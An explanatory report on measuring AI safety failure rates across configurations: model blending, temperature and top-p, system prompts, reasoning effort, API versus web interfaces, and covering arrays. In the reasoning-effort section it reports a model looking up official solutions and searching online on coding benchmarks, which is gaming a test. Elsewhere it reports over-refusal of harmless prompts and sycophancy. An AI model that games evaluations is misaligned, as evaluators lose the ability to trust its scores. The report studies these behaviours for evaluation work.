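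| w | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

The most striking change is between w = 1 and w = 0.9. If ToxiGen scores followed a straight line between the endpoints, adding 10% of the base model would lower Gemma's score by about 4 points and Qwen's by about 2. They actually fell by 28 and 25 points. Hu and colleagues tested nothing between 0.9 and 1, so we don't know how little of the base model is enough to cause the drop.

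A deployer would not have learned this from ordinary benchmarks. At w = 0.9, Gemma still followed 76% of instructions, compared with 77% for the instruction-tuned model. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the best blend, at w = 0.4, beat both endpoints. Hu and colleagues suggest w = 0.5 as a simple default that works well across benchmarks, but at that weight Gemma's ToxiGen score was no better than the base model's.

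The method of averaging can also matter. Most of these experiments used spherical interpolation, which moves from one set of weights to the other along an arc. With straight-line interpolation on Qwen2.5-7B, the share of instructions followed went up and down as w increased: 23% at w = 0.2, 43% at 0.3, 27% at 0.4, 50% at 0.5 and 33% at 0.6. The base model scored 29%, so two of these blends did worse than both parents. With spherical interpolation, the score rose steadily over the same range. On the other four benchmarks, the two methods' scores were within about two points of each other, so the swings may reflect how this benchmark scores small differences in format more than a real loss of ability. Either way, an evaluator should test blends made with the deployer's method.

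### Is a blend at least as safe as the base model?

Hu and colleagues argue that any such blend is inherently "at least as safe as the base model alone", and that it adds no new risk because the base model is already public.

Their own measurements don't support the word "inherently". All nine Qwen blends scored 1.0 to 2.5 points lower on ToxiGen than the Qwen base model. On WMDP, all nine Gemma blends and six of the nine Qwen blends showed more hazardous knowledge than their base models. The differences are small and reported without confidence intervals, and the nine blends answered the same questions, so their results aren't independent. They don't show that blending makes a model much more dangerous than its base. But the arithmetic of blending doesn't guarantee that every blend is at least as safe as the base model, and the data give no reason to assume it.

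The argument about public availability is also incomplete. Base models follow instructions poorly. Gemma's base model followed 19% of instructions, while the blend at w = 0.5 followed 47% and was no safer on ToxiGen, so someone looking for harmful help might well find the blend more useful. In any case, an evaluator has to compare the blend's failure rate with the tolerance ε, because a blend can be safer than its base model and still fail too often to release.

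Blending can improve safety if the models are chosen for that purpose. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned safety-trained chat models on mathematics or medical questions, which weakened their refusals. They also trained a second version of each original chat model on safe answers to harmful prompts, then blended the two versions only in layers where the first fine-tuning had moved the weights away from a direction associated with safety. For Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, blending reduced the share of unsafe responses on one set of harmful prompts from 28.3% to 8.8%, below the original chat model's 11.3%, and accuracy in mathematics did not fall.

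Both components in that experiment derive from a model with safety training, whereas Hu and colleagues mixed in a model without such training. This probably explains much of the contrast. However, selective blending adds another adjustable setting, the threshold for deciding which layers to blend. Raising it made the models safer but worse at their tasks.

### Choosing blends from a simplex lattice

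A sweep along one line cannot cover every blend of more than two models. Suppose a company blends five specialised models, with weights w₁ to w₅ that cannot be negative and must sum to one. The set of all such blends is called a simplex, which is a line segment for two models, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Food scientists and chemists face the same constraint when they vary the proportions of ingredients, and in 1958 the statistician Henry Scheffé published the simplex lattice, a design for such experiments.

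A lattice of degree m contains every blend of q models whose weights are multiples of 1/m. Each blend is one way of dividing m equal portions among the q models, so the lattice has C(q + m − 1, m) blends. For q = 5 and m = 2, that is C(6, 2) = 15 blends: the five models on their own and the ten half-and-half pairs.

The evaluator measures the failure rate of each model, Rᵢ, and of each pair, Rᵢⱼ, and then fits a quadratic:

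R̂(w) = β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + β₃w₃ + β₄w₄ + β₅w₅
+ β₁₂w₁w₂ + β₁₃w₁w₃ + β₁₄w₁w₄ + β₁₅w₁w₅ + β₂₃w₂w₃
+ β₂₄w₂w₄ + β₂₅w₂w₅ + β₃₄w₃w₄ + β₃₅w₃w₅ + β₄₅w₄w₅

It needs no constant and no squared terms. Because the weights sum to one, w₁² equals w₁(1 − w₂ − w₃ − w₄ − w₅), which the other terms already cover. That leaves 15 coefficients for 15 measurements. Setting one weight to 1 gives βᵢ = Rᵢ. Setting two weights to ½ gives Rᵢⱼ = (βᵢ + βⱼ)/2 + βᵢⱼ/4, and so

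βᵢⱼ = 4Rᵢⱼ − 2Rᵢ − 2Rⱼ

Suppose all five models fail on 1% of requests, as does every equal blend of two models except the blend of models 1 and 2, which fails on 6%. Then β₁₂ = 24 − 2 − 2 = 20 percentage points, and the other pair coefficients are zero. The quadratic predicts a failure rate of 4.2% for a blend with weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 on models 1, 2 and 3, and 1.8% for an equal blend of all five.

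Random measurement error has little effect on predictions near the centre. If every measured rate has the same standard error, and the errors are independent, the prediction for the equal five-way blend has a standard error only 57% as large. The greater risk is that the true failure rate isn't quadratic. No blend in this lattice contains more than two models, so a failure that requires three of them together won't appear in the data. The curve also passes exactly through all 15 measurements, so the evaluator needs to test extra blends to find out whether it fits anywhere else. A lattice of degree 3 includes equal three-way blends but requires 35 evaluations in total.

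Lattices can miss narrow problems even with two components. With the other three dials of the four-dial assistant in their dangerous positions, an evaluator who tests w at 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 finds a failure rate of 1% each time. The fitted curve is therefore flat, although the true rate at w = 0.45 is 20%. To be sure of testing a blend between 0.4 and 0.5, the evaluator needs steps smaller than 0.1, which means at least 12 blends. With five components, a lattice that fine has 1,365 blends.

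### How well the quadratic predicts

*SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026) uses the degree-2 lattice to find good blends of language models with little computation. It blends eight specialised versions each of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B: two for following instructions, two for mathematics, two for coding, one for languages and one for safety. Eight versions require 36 evaluations, which took about five hours on one graphics processor for Gemma and four for Llama. SLIM fits the quadratic to the average of five scores, one for each of these skills, and picks the weights with the highest predicted average.

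To check the predictions, Jeong and colleagues measured 150 random blends that each contained all eight models. The rank correlation between predicted and measured averages was 0.94 for Gemma and 0.96 for Llama, with typical errors of 1.9 and 1.1 points on a 100-point scale. They also tested the 15-blend case on two different sets of five models, using 50 new blends for each set. The rank correlations were between 0.88 and 0.97, with typical errors of 0.8 to 2.2 points.

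Predictions of the average were more accurate than predictions of safety, which Jeong and colleagues measured as the percentage of harmful requests that the model refused. The quadratic ranked blends by safety very well, but its typical error was 9.2 points for Gemma and 4.4 for Llama. For the Gemma blend that SLIM selected, the predicted refusal rate was 96.0% and the measured rate was 84.4%. If an evaluator allowed the model to fail to refuse at most 5% of harmful requests, this blend would pass on the predicted rate of 4.0% but not on the measured rate of 15.6%. Selection makes such overestimates more likely, because an optimiser favours blends for which the fitted curve happens to be too high. A developer can use the curve to choose a blend, but the evaluator still has to test the blend that is released.

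The lattice was worth using. When Jeong and colleagues fitted the same quadratic to 36 random blends by ordinary least squares, the typical error for Gemma was 33.6 points, although a more cautious fitting method reduced it to 2.9. Fits to random blends usually ranked the remaining blends better than fits to the lattice did once they used 60 blends for Gemma and 105 for Llama. Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each blend using earlier results, found blends about as good as SLIM's.

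SLIM's choice also depends on how much the developer values safety. Jeong and colleagues multiplied the safety score by a factor c before averaging, where c = 1 gives it the same importance as each of the other four scores. The safety model's share of the selected blend changed as follows:

| c | Share in Gemma blend | Share in Llama blend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0% |
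| 0.25 | 3% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

These shares come from the fitted curves, not from new measurements. They show that a modest change in a developer's priorities can remove the safety component altogether. A large safety share isn't automatically better, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. The Llama blend selected at c = 1 refused an average of 16% of harmless prompts, the highest rate among the 11 methods the researchers compared.

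### Weights that sum to more than one

A simplex covers only weights that sum to one, but anyone with the component models can use weights outside it. Hu and colleagues tried this with Gemma-3-12B by adding more than the full task vector for instruction-following. The share of instructions followed fell from 77% at w = 1 to 59% at w = 1.5 and 10% at w = 2.

Jeong and colleagues multiplied all the weights in their selected blends by the same factor. Doubling them cut Llama's coding score from 57 to 0.4. Tripling them reduced its mathematics score to less than 1 and its coding score to zero, but its safety score was 82, about the same as before. As with very strong steering, an evaluator who tested only safety would have passed a broken model.

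Larger sums can also be useful. Multiplying the weights by 1.5 raised Gemma's average on tests not used for selection from 50.6 to 53.7. On Llama, less restricted searches found blends with sums above 2.5 that beat SLIM's on the benchmarks used for selection. Developers therefore have a reason to use blends outside the simplex, and an evaluator who has tested only the simplex can't assume that the results apply to them. Repeating the eight-model lattice at K different sums would take 36 × K evaluations.

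### Forecasting interference before building the blend

Blending more models also creates more chances for them to interfere with one another. *Watch Where You Linearize* (Hidekel and Raviv, November 2026) reported that one blending method averaged 81% accuracy with eight image classifiers, 77% with 14 and 71% with 20. The larger sets included different tasks, so the number of models may not explain the whole decline.

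Their main contribution is a way to predict interference without building the blend. Let z(θ) be the scores that a model with weights θ assigns to the possible answers for some sample inputs. If we add a fraction α of model B's task vector to model A, then

z(θ_A + ατ_B) ≈ z(θ_A) + αJτ_B

where J contains the derivatives of A's scores with respect to its weights. A computer can calculate the product Jτ_B directly, without storing the enormous matrix J. The result estimates how every score will change, and therefore which answers will change. The approximation ignores curvature, so its error grows roughly with α² when α is small.

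The forecast worked well for small additions. Hidekel and Raviv tested every ordered pair of six image classifiers. At α = 0.2, the forecast was off by 0.13 percentage points of accuracy on average, compared with 0.26 for assuming that nothing would change. Only 1% of answers changed, but the forecast predicted 82% of those changes, and 79% of the changes it predicted occurred. At α = 0.4, it predicted 75% of the changes, and 68% of the changes it predicted occurred.

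Complete blends of all six models were much harder to predict. With a single calculation, the average error in predicted accuracy was between 3.5 and 11.8 points, depending on the blending method. Calculating the derivatives at two points between model A and the blend reduced the error to between 1.1 and 3.2 points, but this requires the weights of partial blends. Using the base model's derivatives instead of model A's gave a predicted change almost unrelated to the real one, because the base model's derivatives change direction early in fine-tuning.

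The evidence for language models is limited to small pilots. In these, the forecast predicted changes in next-token scores fairly well on fixed text, but it could not identify which responses would get worse when the model generated its own text. An evaluator needs that information to estimate R.

Measuring interference inside a finished blend cannot replace grading its responses either. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu (2026) compared blends of small language models with the sum of their task vectors' separate effects. When the prompts used an instruction template, the discrepancy in next-token probabilities grew 111-fold between two and six blended models. But in blends whose performance had collapsed, removing the corresponding discrepancy from the activations repaired none of the damage. The blending method that best preserved behaviour also had the highest measured interference,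 so a developer who relied on this measure would have chosen the wrong blend.

Forecasts could still help an evaluator decide what to test first. Hidekel and Raviv used one set of stored derivatives to rank all 57 combinations of two or more of their six image classifiers. Their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the measured accuracies. If something similar works for language models, an evaluator could start with the combinations that are predicted to perform worst and grade their actual responses.

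## System prompts, temperature and reasoning effort

Blending and steering require access to a model's weights or activations, which most deployers don't have. Deployers instead write a system prompt, choose a level of reasoning effort and, where the provider still allows it, set the temperature.

### How sampling settings change what a model can write

At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the top-scoring token, so in principle each request has one possible response. At any temperature above 0, every token has some probability. The same responses are therefore possible at temperatures of 0.1 and 2, but their probabilities differ.

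Many systems also cut off unlikely tokens, which changes the set of tokens that can be sampled. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. Top-p sampling keeps tokens in order of probability until their total reaches p, then drops the rest. Software usually applies the temperature first, so the number of tokens top-p keeps depends on T.

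Take four candidate tokens with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 7% and 3% at T = 1. Changing the temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales:

| T | A | B | C | D | Kept by top-p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.5% | 7.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% | A, B |
| 1 | 70.0% | 20.0% | 7.0% | 3.0% | A, B, C |
| 2 | 48.6% | 26.0% | 15.4% | 10.1% | A, B, C, D |

Suppose D begins an unacceptable answer. With top-p at 0.95, the model can't produce D at T = 0.5 or T = 1. At about T = 1.25, D enters the set of tokens that top-p keeps, and its probability jumps from zero to 5%. An evaluator who tested at 1 and 1.2 would never see D. Any bound on the effect of a small temperature change therefore has to allow for top-p separately. Top-k with k = 2, by contrast, would keep only A and B at every temperature.

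Small probabilities also add up over a response. If each of 200 tokens has a 0.1% chance of taking the text in a bad direction, the chance that at least one does is 18%.

### Asking the same question again

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how consistently four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters refused 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five different random seeds at each of four temperatures. He used no system prompt and turned off top-p and top-k sampling. Another language model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

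Larsen's stability index for a request is

SSI = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / N

where the n's count the labels and N is the number of responses. An index of 1 means that every response got the same label. It measures only consistency, so a model that complied every time would also score 1. Averaged over the four models, the index for five responses at one temperature fell from 0.977 at T = 0 to 0.942 at T = 1.

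The share of requests whose five responses did not all get the same label changed more:

| T | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

These flip rates depend on how many times the evaluator sends each request. If each response to a request has a 5% chance of getting an unusual label, about 23% of sets of five responses will contain a flip, as will about 64% of sets of 20. Many flips are between refusal and partial compliance. Over all 20 responses, 24.9% of requests flipped on average, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

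The flips at T = 0 have two causes. Rounding on graphics processors can vary between runs, so the most likely token sometimes changes. Llama's five responses were identical for 73% of requests, and Qwen 2.5's for 18%. The judge also sometimes gave identical responses different labels, which accounts for at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at T = 0.

Compliance with harmful requests was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%, even though answers were least consistent there. Larsen suggests that the models may have written less coherent text at that temperature and so failed to engage with the requests. He did not measure coherence, and sampling at T = 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, so widespread gibberish would be surprising. A coherence score would help to settle the question, as it would for strong steering.

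### What one response per request can establish

At temperature 0, a single Llama response matched the majority label of all five responses 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1, the match rate fell to 90.3%, but using three responses raised it to 94.8%. Larsen therefore recommends more responses per request at higher temperatures.

The majority label is a questionable target for a safety evaluation, though. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. Its majority label is "refuse", but users who send it will get the full passage 15% of the time. An evaluator has to send the same request repeatedly to find such cases. If a model fails on a request 10% of the time, a single response will miss the problem nine times out of ten, and the evaluator needs 29 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

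If the evaluator wants only the average failure rate at one setting, however, new requests are worth more than repeats. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model fails on request i. With N randomly drawn requests and m responses to each, the variance of the measured failure rate is

Var(pᵢ)/N + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(Nm)

For a fixed total of Nm responses, the standard error is smallest at m = 1. Suppose the model fails half the time on a tenth of requests and never on the others, so that the overall failure rate R is 5%. The standard error is then 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 requests and one response each, but 1.2 points with 200 requests and five responses each.

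Sampling one response per request at one temperature is therefore an efficient way to estimate R at that temperature. But it is a weak test of whether the model reliably refuses any particular request, and it gives no direct evidence about other temperatures.

Tests of accuracy can't replace the missing safety tests. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) varied temperature between 0 and 0.7 and top-p between 0.9 and 0.95 on two multiple-choice benchmarks in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. None of their eight sweeps showed a significant change in accuracy. Refusals became noticeably less consistent over the same range of temperatures in the models Larsen tested, although those models were different and smaller.

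Evaluators also need to keep the judge's settings fixed. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that harmful-response rates for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across twelve wordings of the judge's instructions. If an evaluator rewords those instructions between tests at two temperatures, the new wording could account for the entire apparent effect of temperature.

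### Defining a class of system prompts

Unlike temperatures, system prompts have no halfway points and no natural distance between them. Counting changed words doesn't work, because deleting "not" from "do not recommend doses" reverses the instruction, while a complete rewrite can leave behaviour much the same. Software can turn prompts into lists of numbers and measure the distance between the lists, but a small distance does not guarantee a small difference in R.

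A model's worst failure rate across all possible system prompts would not help anyone choose between models. One possible prompt tells the model to answer every medical question wrongly, and a capable model that follows instructions may well do so. Its worst failure rate would then be close to 100%, and the same would be true of many other useful models.

The evaluator therefore has to say which system prompts a result covers. The simplest way is to list the approved prompts, such as the 20 for the four-dial assistant. The evaluator can test every prompt on the list, and the deployer can check automatically that the product uses one of them, character for character. If someone edits a prompt, the evaluator has to test the new version.

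A template is a fixed text with slots for details such as the company's name, the date or the tone. If one slot has 5 tones and another has 12 product names, the template can produce 60 texts. Adding a date slot that covers one year raises the number to 21,900. Testing them all would take a lot of work, but the number is still finite unless a slot accepts free text.

The third option is a distribution of prompts, such as a random sample of those that customers have written. The evaluator can then make claims about the average failure rate and the share of prompts whose failure rate exceeds the tolerance, as long as future prompts resemble the sample. These claims do not cover the worst prompt, which the evaluator would have to look for by automated search.

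Averaging can hide a bad prompt even in a short list. When the other three dials of the four-dial assistant are in their dangerous positions, it fails on 1% of requests with each of 19 prompts and on 20% with one other. The average is 1.95%, which is within the 5% tolerance. An evaluator with a list of approved prompts should therefore report the failure rate for each one.

### How much system prompts matter

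Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, tested a template with a single slot, the current date. They ran nine open models with every date in 2024 and kept everything else fixed, including the random choices. None of the multiple-choice questions depended on the date, yet accuracy on them differed by an average of 2.5 percentage points between the best and worst dates. The average difference was 4.8 points for writing code and 7.8 points for school mathematics, where the model writes out its reasoning and an early change can affect everything after it. The largest difference in mathematics was 14.4 points.

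These are differences between the extremes of a year, so they exaggerate what a tester would see from one day to the next. For Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge questions, the standard deviation across dates was 0.78% of average accuracy, the same as across six wordings of the system instruction. When a date raised or lowered one model's accuracy, another model's moved in the same direction only 51% of the time, so an evaluator can't correct for the date but can fix and report it. Fixing the date isn't always possible with a commercial model. OpenAI's servers inserted the date into GPT-5.1's instructions, and its score on one benchmark of science questions varied by up to 4 points within a week.

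Some measured differences between prompts are smaller. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's technical report on a small open model, compared three models on prompts that differed in wording, level of detail, answer format and where the problem appeared. It averaged eight runs for each prompt, which removes much of the random variation. The standard deviations across prompts were between 0.3 and 1.9 points on the four reported benchmarks.

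Whether system prompts or random differences between responses cause more variation in results depends on the task. *p1* (2026), a paper on improving system prompts automatically, separated the two by subtracting the variation among repeated responses from the total. System prompts mattered more than random variation on IFBench, which tests whether models follow instructions, and less on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. Evaluators need to correct for random variation in the same way before they call one approved prompt worse than another. If a model's true failure rate is 5% under each of 20 prompts and an evaluator tests each prompt with 200 new requests, the highest and lowest measured failure rates will typically differ by about 6 percentage points through chance alone.

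All these results concern accuracy or instruction-following. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) made the largest comparison for safety in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, such as Answer, Refuse, Clarify and Safe Help, and tested 13 models on the same safe and unsafe requests under each prompt. Each family had vague prompts, explicit prompts, and explicit prompts with a default action for doubtful cases.

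A model can refuse more unsafe requests because it recognises them better or because it refuses more of everything. To separate these, let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model separates safe from unsafe requests better. A lower c means that it refuses more readily.

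System prompts mostly changed c, which averaged 0.553 under the Answer prompts and 0.302 under the Refuse prompts, and was higher under the Answer prompts in all 13 models. d′ differed little between prompt families. It was 2.46 for Answer and 2.25 for Evidence, which tells the model to rely on the available evidence. Clearer prompts made models refuse more without reliably improving d′.

With d′ fixed at 2.4, the change in c from Answer to Refuse reduces the share of unsafe requests that the model does not refuse from 26% to 18%, but raises the share of safe requests that it refuses from 4.0% to 6.7%. An evaluation with only unsafe requests would show the improvement but not the increase in refusals of safe requests.

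The figures for the strongest models are much less certain, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests. The main judge was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which received the responses without the requests. The system prompts also addressed safety directly, so the results don't show how much a prompt about tone or brand would change refusals.

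### More reasoning can make a model safer or less safe

The same effort level means different things on different models partly because developers implement the levels in different ways. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods. For example, OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in the system prompt, while Qwen3 interrupts reasoning when it reaches a token budget.

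Sun and colleagues tested eight models on four benchmarks. The models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but not always. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at the next level up. At the higher level, it failed eight tasks it had previously solved and solved five it had previously failed. Each task ran only once per level, and a follow-up with four runs found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them. The reversals are therefore weak evidence that extra effort harms performance on particular tasks, but a pass at low effort does not guarantee a pass at high effort.

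The change in how models worked was much clearer. In SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, the project's history can contain the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at "xhigh", the level above high. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, the model still tried to find answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, and its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. If the evaluator counts looking up the answer as a failure, the failure rate in the original environment is almost five times as high at xhigh as at low.

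Turning reasoning off can make an agent take more steps, which gives it more opportunities to do something harmful. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning level, the agent called the model an average of 21.5 times with no reasoning and 5.4 times at low effort.

In safety tests, more reasoning made some models safer and others less safe. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, found that in the shortest context tested, gpt-oss-120b safely handled 72% of requests with implied harmful aims at low effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's score for degraded alignment under adversarial inputs rose from 7.3% without reasoning to 16.6% with a reasoning length of 4,096. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that in the same set of adversarial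 tests, reasoning made gpt-oss-120b safer and Qwen3-32B less safe. A developer therefore can't infer from results on another model whether more reasoning will make their own model safer.

The safest level of reasoning effort may also lie in the middle. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested models on steering an agent through 36 simulated routes in real time. One model's collision count was 36.8 at low effort, 28.2 at medium and 31.5 at a higher level. Testing only the lowest and highest levels would have suggested that collisions fall as effort rises.

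Higher reasoning effort can also cause failures by making answers late. *Late but Valuable* (2026) reports that moving from a fast mode to low effort improved results on one task, but it found no detectable gain from low to medium or from medium to high on 1,200 instances of another. The share of answers that arrived within ten seconds fell from 99.8% at low effort to 91.1% at high effort. If a product must answer within ten seconds, the 8.9% of answers that were late at high effort would alone exceed a 5% failure tolerance.

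A model has only a handful of effort levels, so an evaluator can test all of them. But five levels and 20 approved system prompts make 100 combinations, even at a single temperature.

### The voting test and the developer interface

People who use a chatbot's website often get a different system prompt, and sometimes different filters and tools, from programmers who use the same model through the API. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, an NPR article from November 2026, describes a dispute over this difference. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven chatbots on voting logistics, such as how and when to vote. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

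Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection could matter a great deal in principle. If a share q of the questions went through the API, the reported failure rate is

R = q R_API + (1 − q) R_web

If q is one half, an overall failure rate of one in three could mean 33% on both interfaces, or 50% through the API and 17% on the web. Testing the web interface separately, as the nonprofit says it did, is the right way to distinguish these cases. How much a "comparable" result shows depends on the number of questions. With 100 independent answers from each interface and failure rates around one third, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points.

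Even if Claude's failure rate on the web were half the reported figure, it would be about 17%, which is still high for questions about how to vote. Its rank among the seven chatbots is less certain.

Research on other tasks shows that API results often don't carry over to the web version, though the web version isn't always better. Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the web. Across nine benchmarks, scores averaged 3.4 points higher through the API. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points higher through the API on avoiding sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

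*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) also found that three of four models were more sycophantic on the web than through the API. DeepSeek showed the opposite on one measure, excessive moral approval, with 82.3% through the API and 43.0% on the web. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an older model, ChatGPT-4o, referred users to help 40 times as often on the web, the kind of difference Anthropic's explanation would predict.

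A tester can't easily recreate the website's behaviour through the API. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the companies' system prompts, the average absolute gap in scores fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the reasoning settings had a significant effect in only one of eight sweeps. The circulated prompts may be incomplete or out of date, and the website and the API may not use exactly the same model.

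Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that testers rated about half of the answers from several models as inaccurate. Meta called the test "meaningless" because it used an API. Testing the website instead would avoid that objection, but the company can change the site during the test. States United's *AI and Elections*, which used consumer interfaces, notes that Google's AI switched to giving only links around 2 February 2026, particularly for election questions.

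A test of what voters see should therefore use the consumer product and record the date of every answer. A company building its own voting assistant on Claude needs test results from the API, with its own system prompt and safeguards in place, because its customers will get the protections of Anthropic's website only if the company can add them.

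## Covering combinations of settings: methods from configurable software

Software engineers faced unmanageable numbers of settings long before language models existed. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, has more than 12,000 options that developers can switch on or off before they build it, which allows more different kernels than there are atoms in the universe. In *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems*, Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues (2016) describe a fault in Libpng, a library for image files, which failed to compile only when one option was on and another was off. An engineer who tested it with everything on and then with everything off would have missed the fault.

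### Covering arrays

A covering array is a list of settings in which every combination of positions of any t dials occurs at least once. The number t is the array's strength. For three on-off switches and t = 2, four settings are enough:

| Switch A | Switch B | Switch C |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | off |
| off | on | on |
| on | off | on |
| on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off. Testing every combination of all the switches would take eight settings, so the saving here is small, but it grows quickly with the number of switches because each setting tests many pairs at once. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an array of six settings that covers every pair for ten switches, which have 1,024 possible settings.

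An array needs at least as many settings as there are combinations of positions on the t dials with the most positions, because each setting contains only one of those combinations. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the size of an array for n parameters (dials) with v values (positions) each grows in proportion to vᵗ log n. Adding a dial therefore enlarges the array only slightly, while adding positions to every dial or raising t enlarges it much more. NIST has built arrays for more than 2,000 parameters, but advises testers to keep the number of values per parameter below about ten.

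### The interaction rule

An array of strength t always includes any failing combination of t or fewer dials, but it may miss larger ones. Records of real failures support using a small t. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In one of those studies, on medical device recalls, 97% of the 109 recalls with enough detail involved flaws that a test of all pairs could have detected, and the most complex flaw required four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.

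Most failures involve one or two parameters, progressively fewer involve three or more, and NIST has not seen one that involves more than six. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. But the proportions vary between programs. In the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, testing all pairs of parameter values found over 80% of some types of bug but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

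If no failure in a system needs more than t parameters, an array of strength t contains a trigger for every failure, so testing the array is as good as testing every setting. Kuhn and his co-authors call this result "pseudoexhaustive" and limit it to software whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events and whose parameters each have a small set of discrete values. For a continuous parameter, the tester has to divide the values into classes and assume that all values in a class behave alike. Kuhn and colleagues also point out that a tester can never know in advance how large t has to be.

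The records may understate how common complex failures are, because they include only failures that somebody noticed. If a failure occurs only when six options have particular values, few users will run into it.

### Ten ways to choose configurations

Medeiros and colleagues compared ten ways of choosing configurations, using 135 known faults in 24 open-source systems written in C. Developers had found some of the faults by hand, and others came from tools that analyse all configurations at once. For each fault, they checked whether each method chose at least one configuration that contained it. They did not run tests on the configurations, so the comparison doesn't depend on how well a particular test detects faults.

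Almost 84% of the faults depended on one or two options:

| Options involved | Faults | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 56% |
| 2 | 38 | 28% |
| 3 | 12 | 9% |
| 4 | 4 | 3% |
| 5 | 3 | 2% |
| 6 | 2 | 1% |
| 7 | 1 | 1% |

The seven-option fault involves more options than any fault in the early data, where the maximum was six. But it occurs when all seven options are off, so testing a single configuration with every option off would expose it. The number of options involved in a fault is therefore only a rough guide to how hard the fault is to find.

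Covering arrays for pairs caught more than 92% of the 135 faults, above the 84% they guarantee, because an array also contains many larger combinations by chance. Arrays of strength five caught all the faults. Testing just two configurations, one with every option on and one with every option off, caught nearly 80%. A pairwise array combined with configurations that each switched off a single option caught 131 faults, with an average of 3.5 configurations per source file.

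These results assumed that every option was free to vary and that each source file could be analysed separately. In a second study, of 47 faults in Linux and the BusyBox toolkit, Medeiros and colleagues dropped such assumptions one at a time. When they applied Linux's 293,826 rules about which options can go together, they could not build a covering array of strength three or higher. One tool ran out of memory at 120 gigabytes, and a developer of another estimated that building one could take months. The pairwise tool took shortcuts that left out some valid pairs, and its configurations caught only 33 of the 47 faults. When the researchers analysed each system as a whole instead of file by file, they could not build a covering array of any strength. Turning everything on and then off was still feasible, and caught 27 of the faults.

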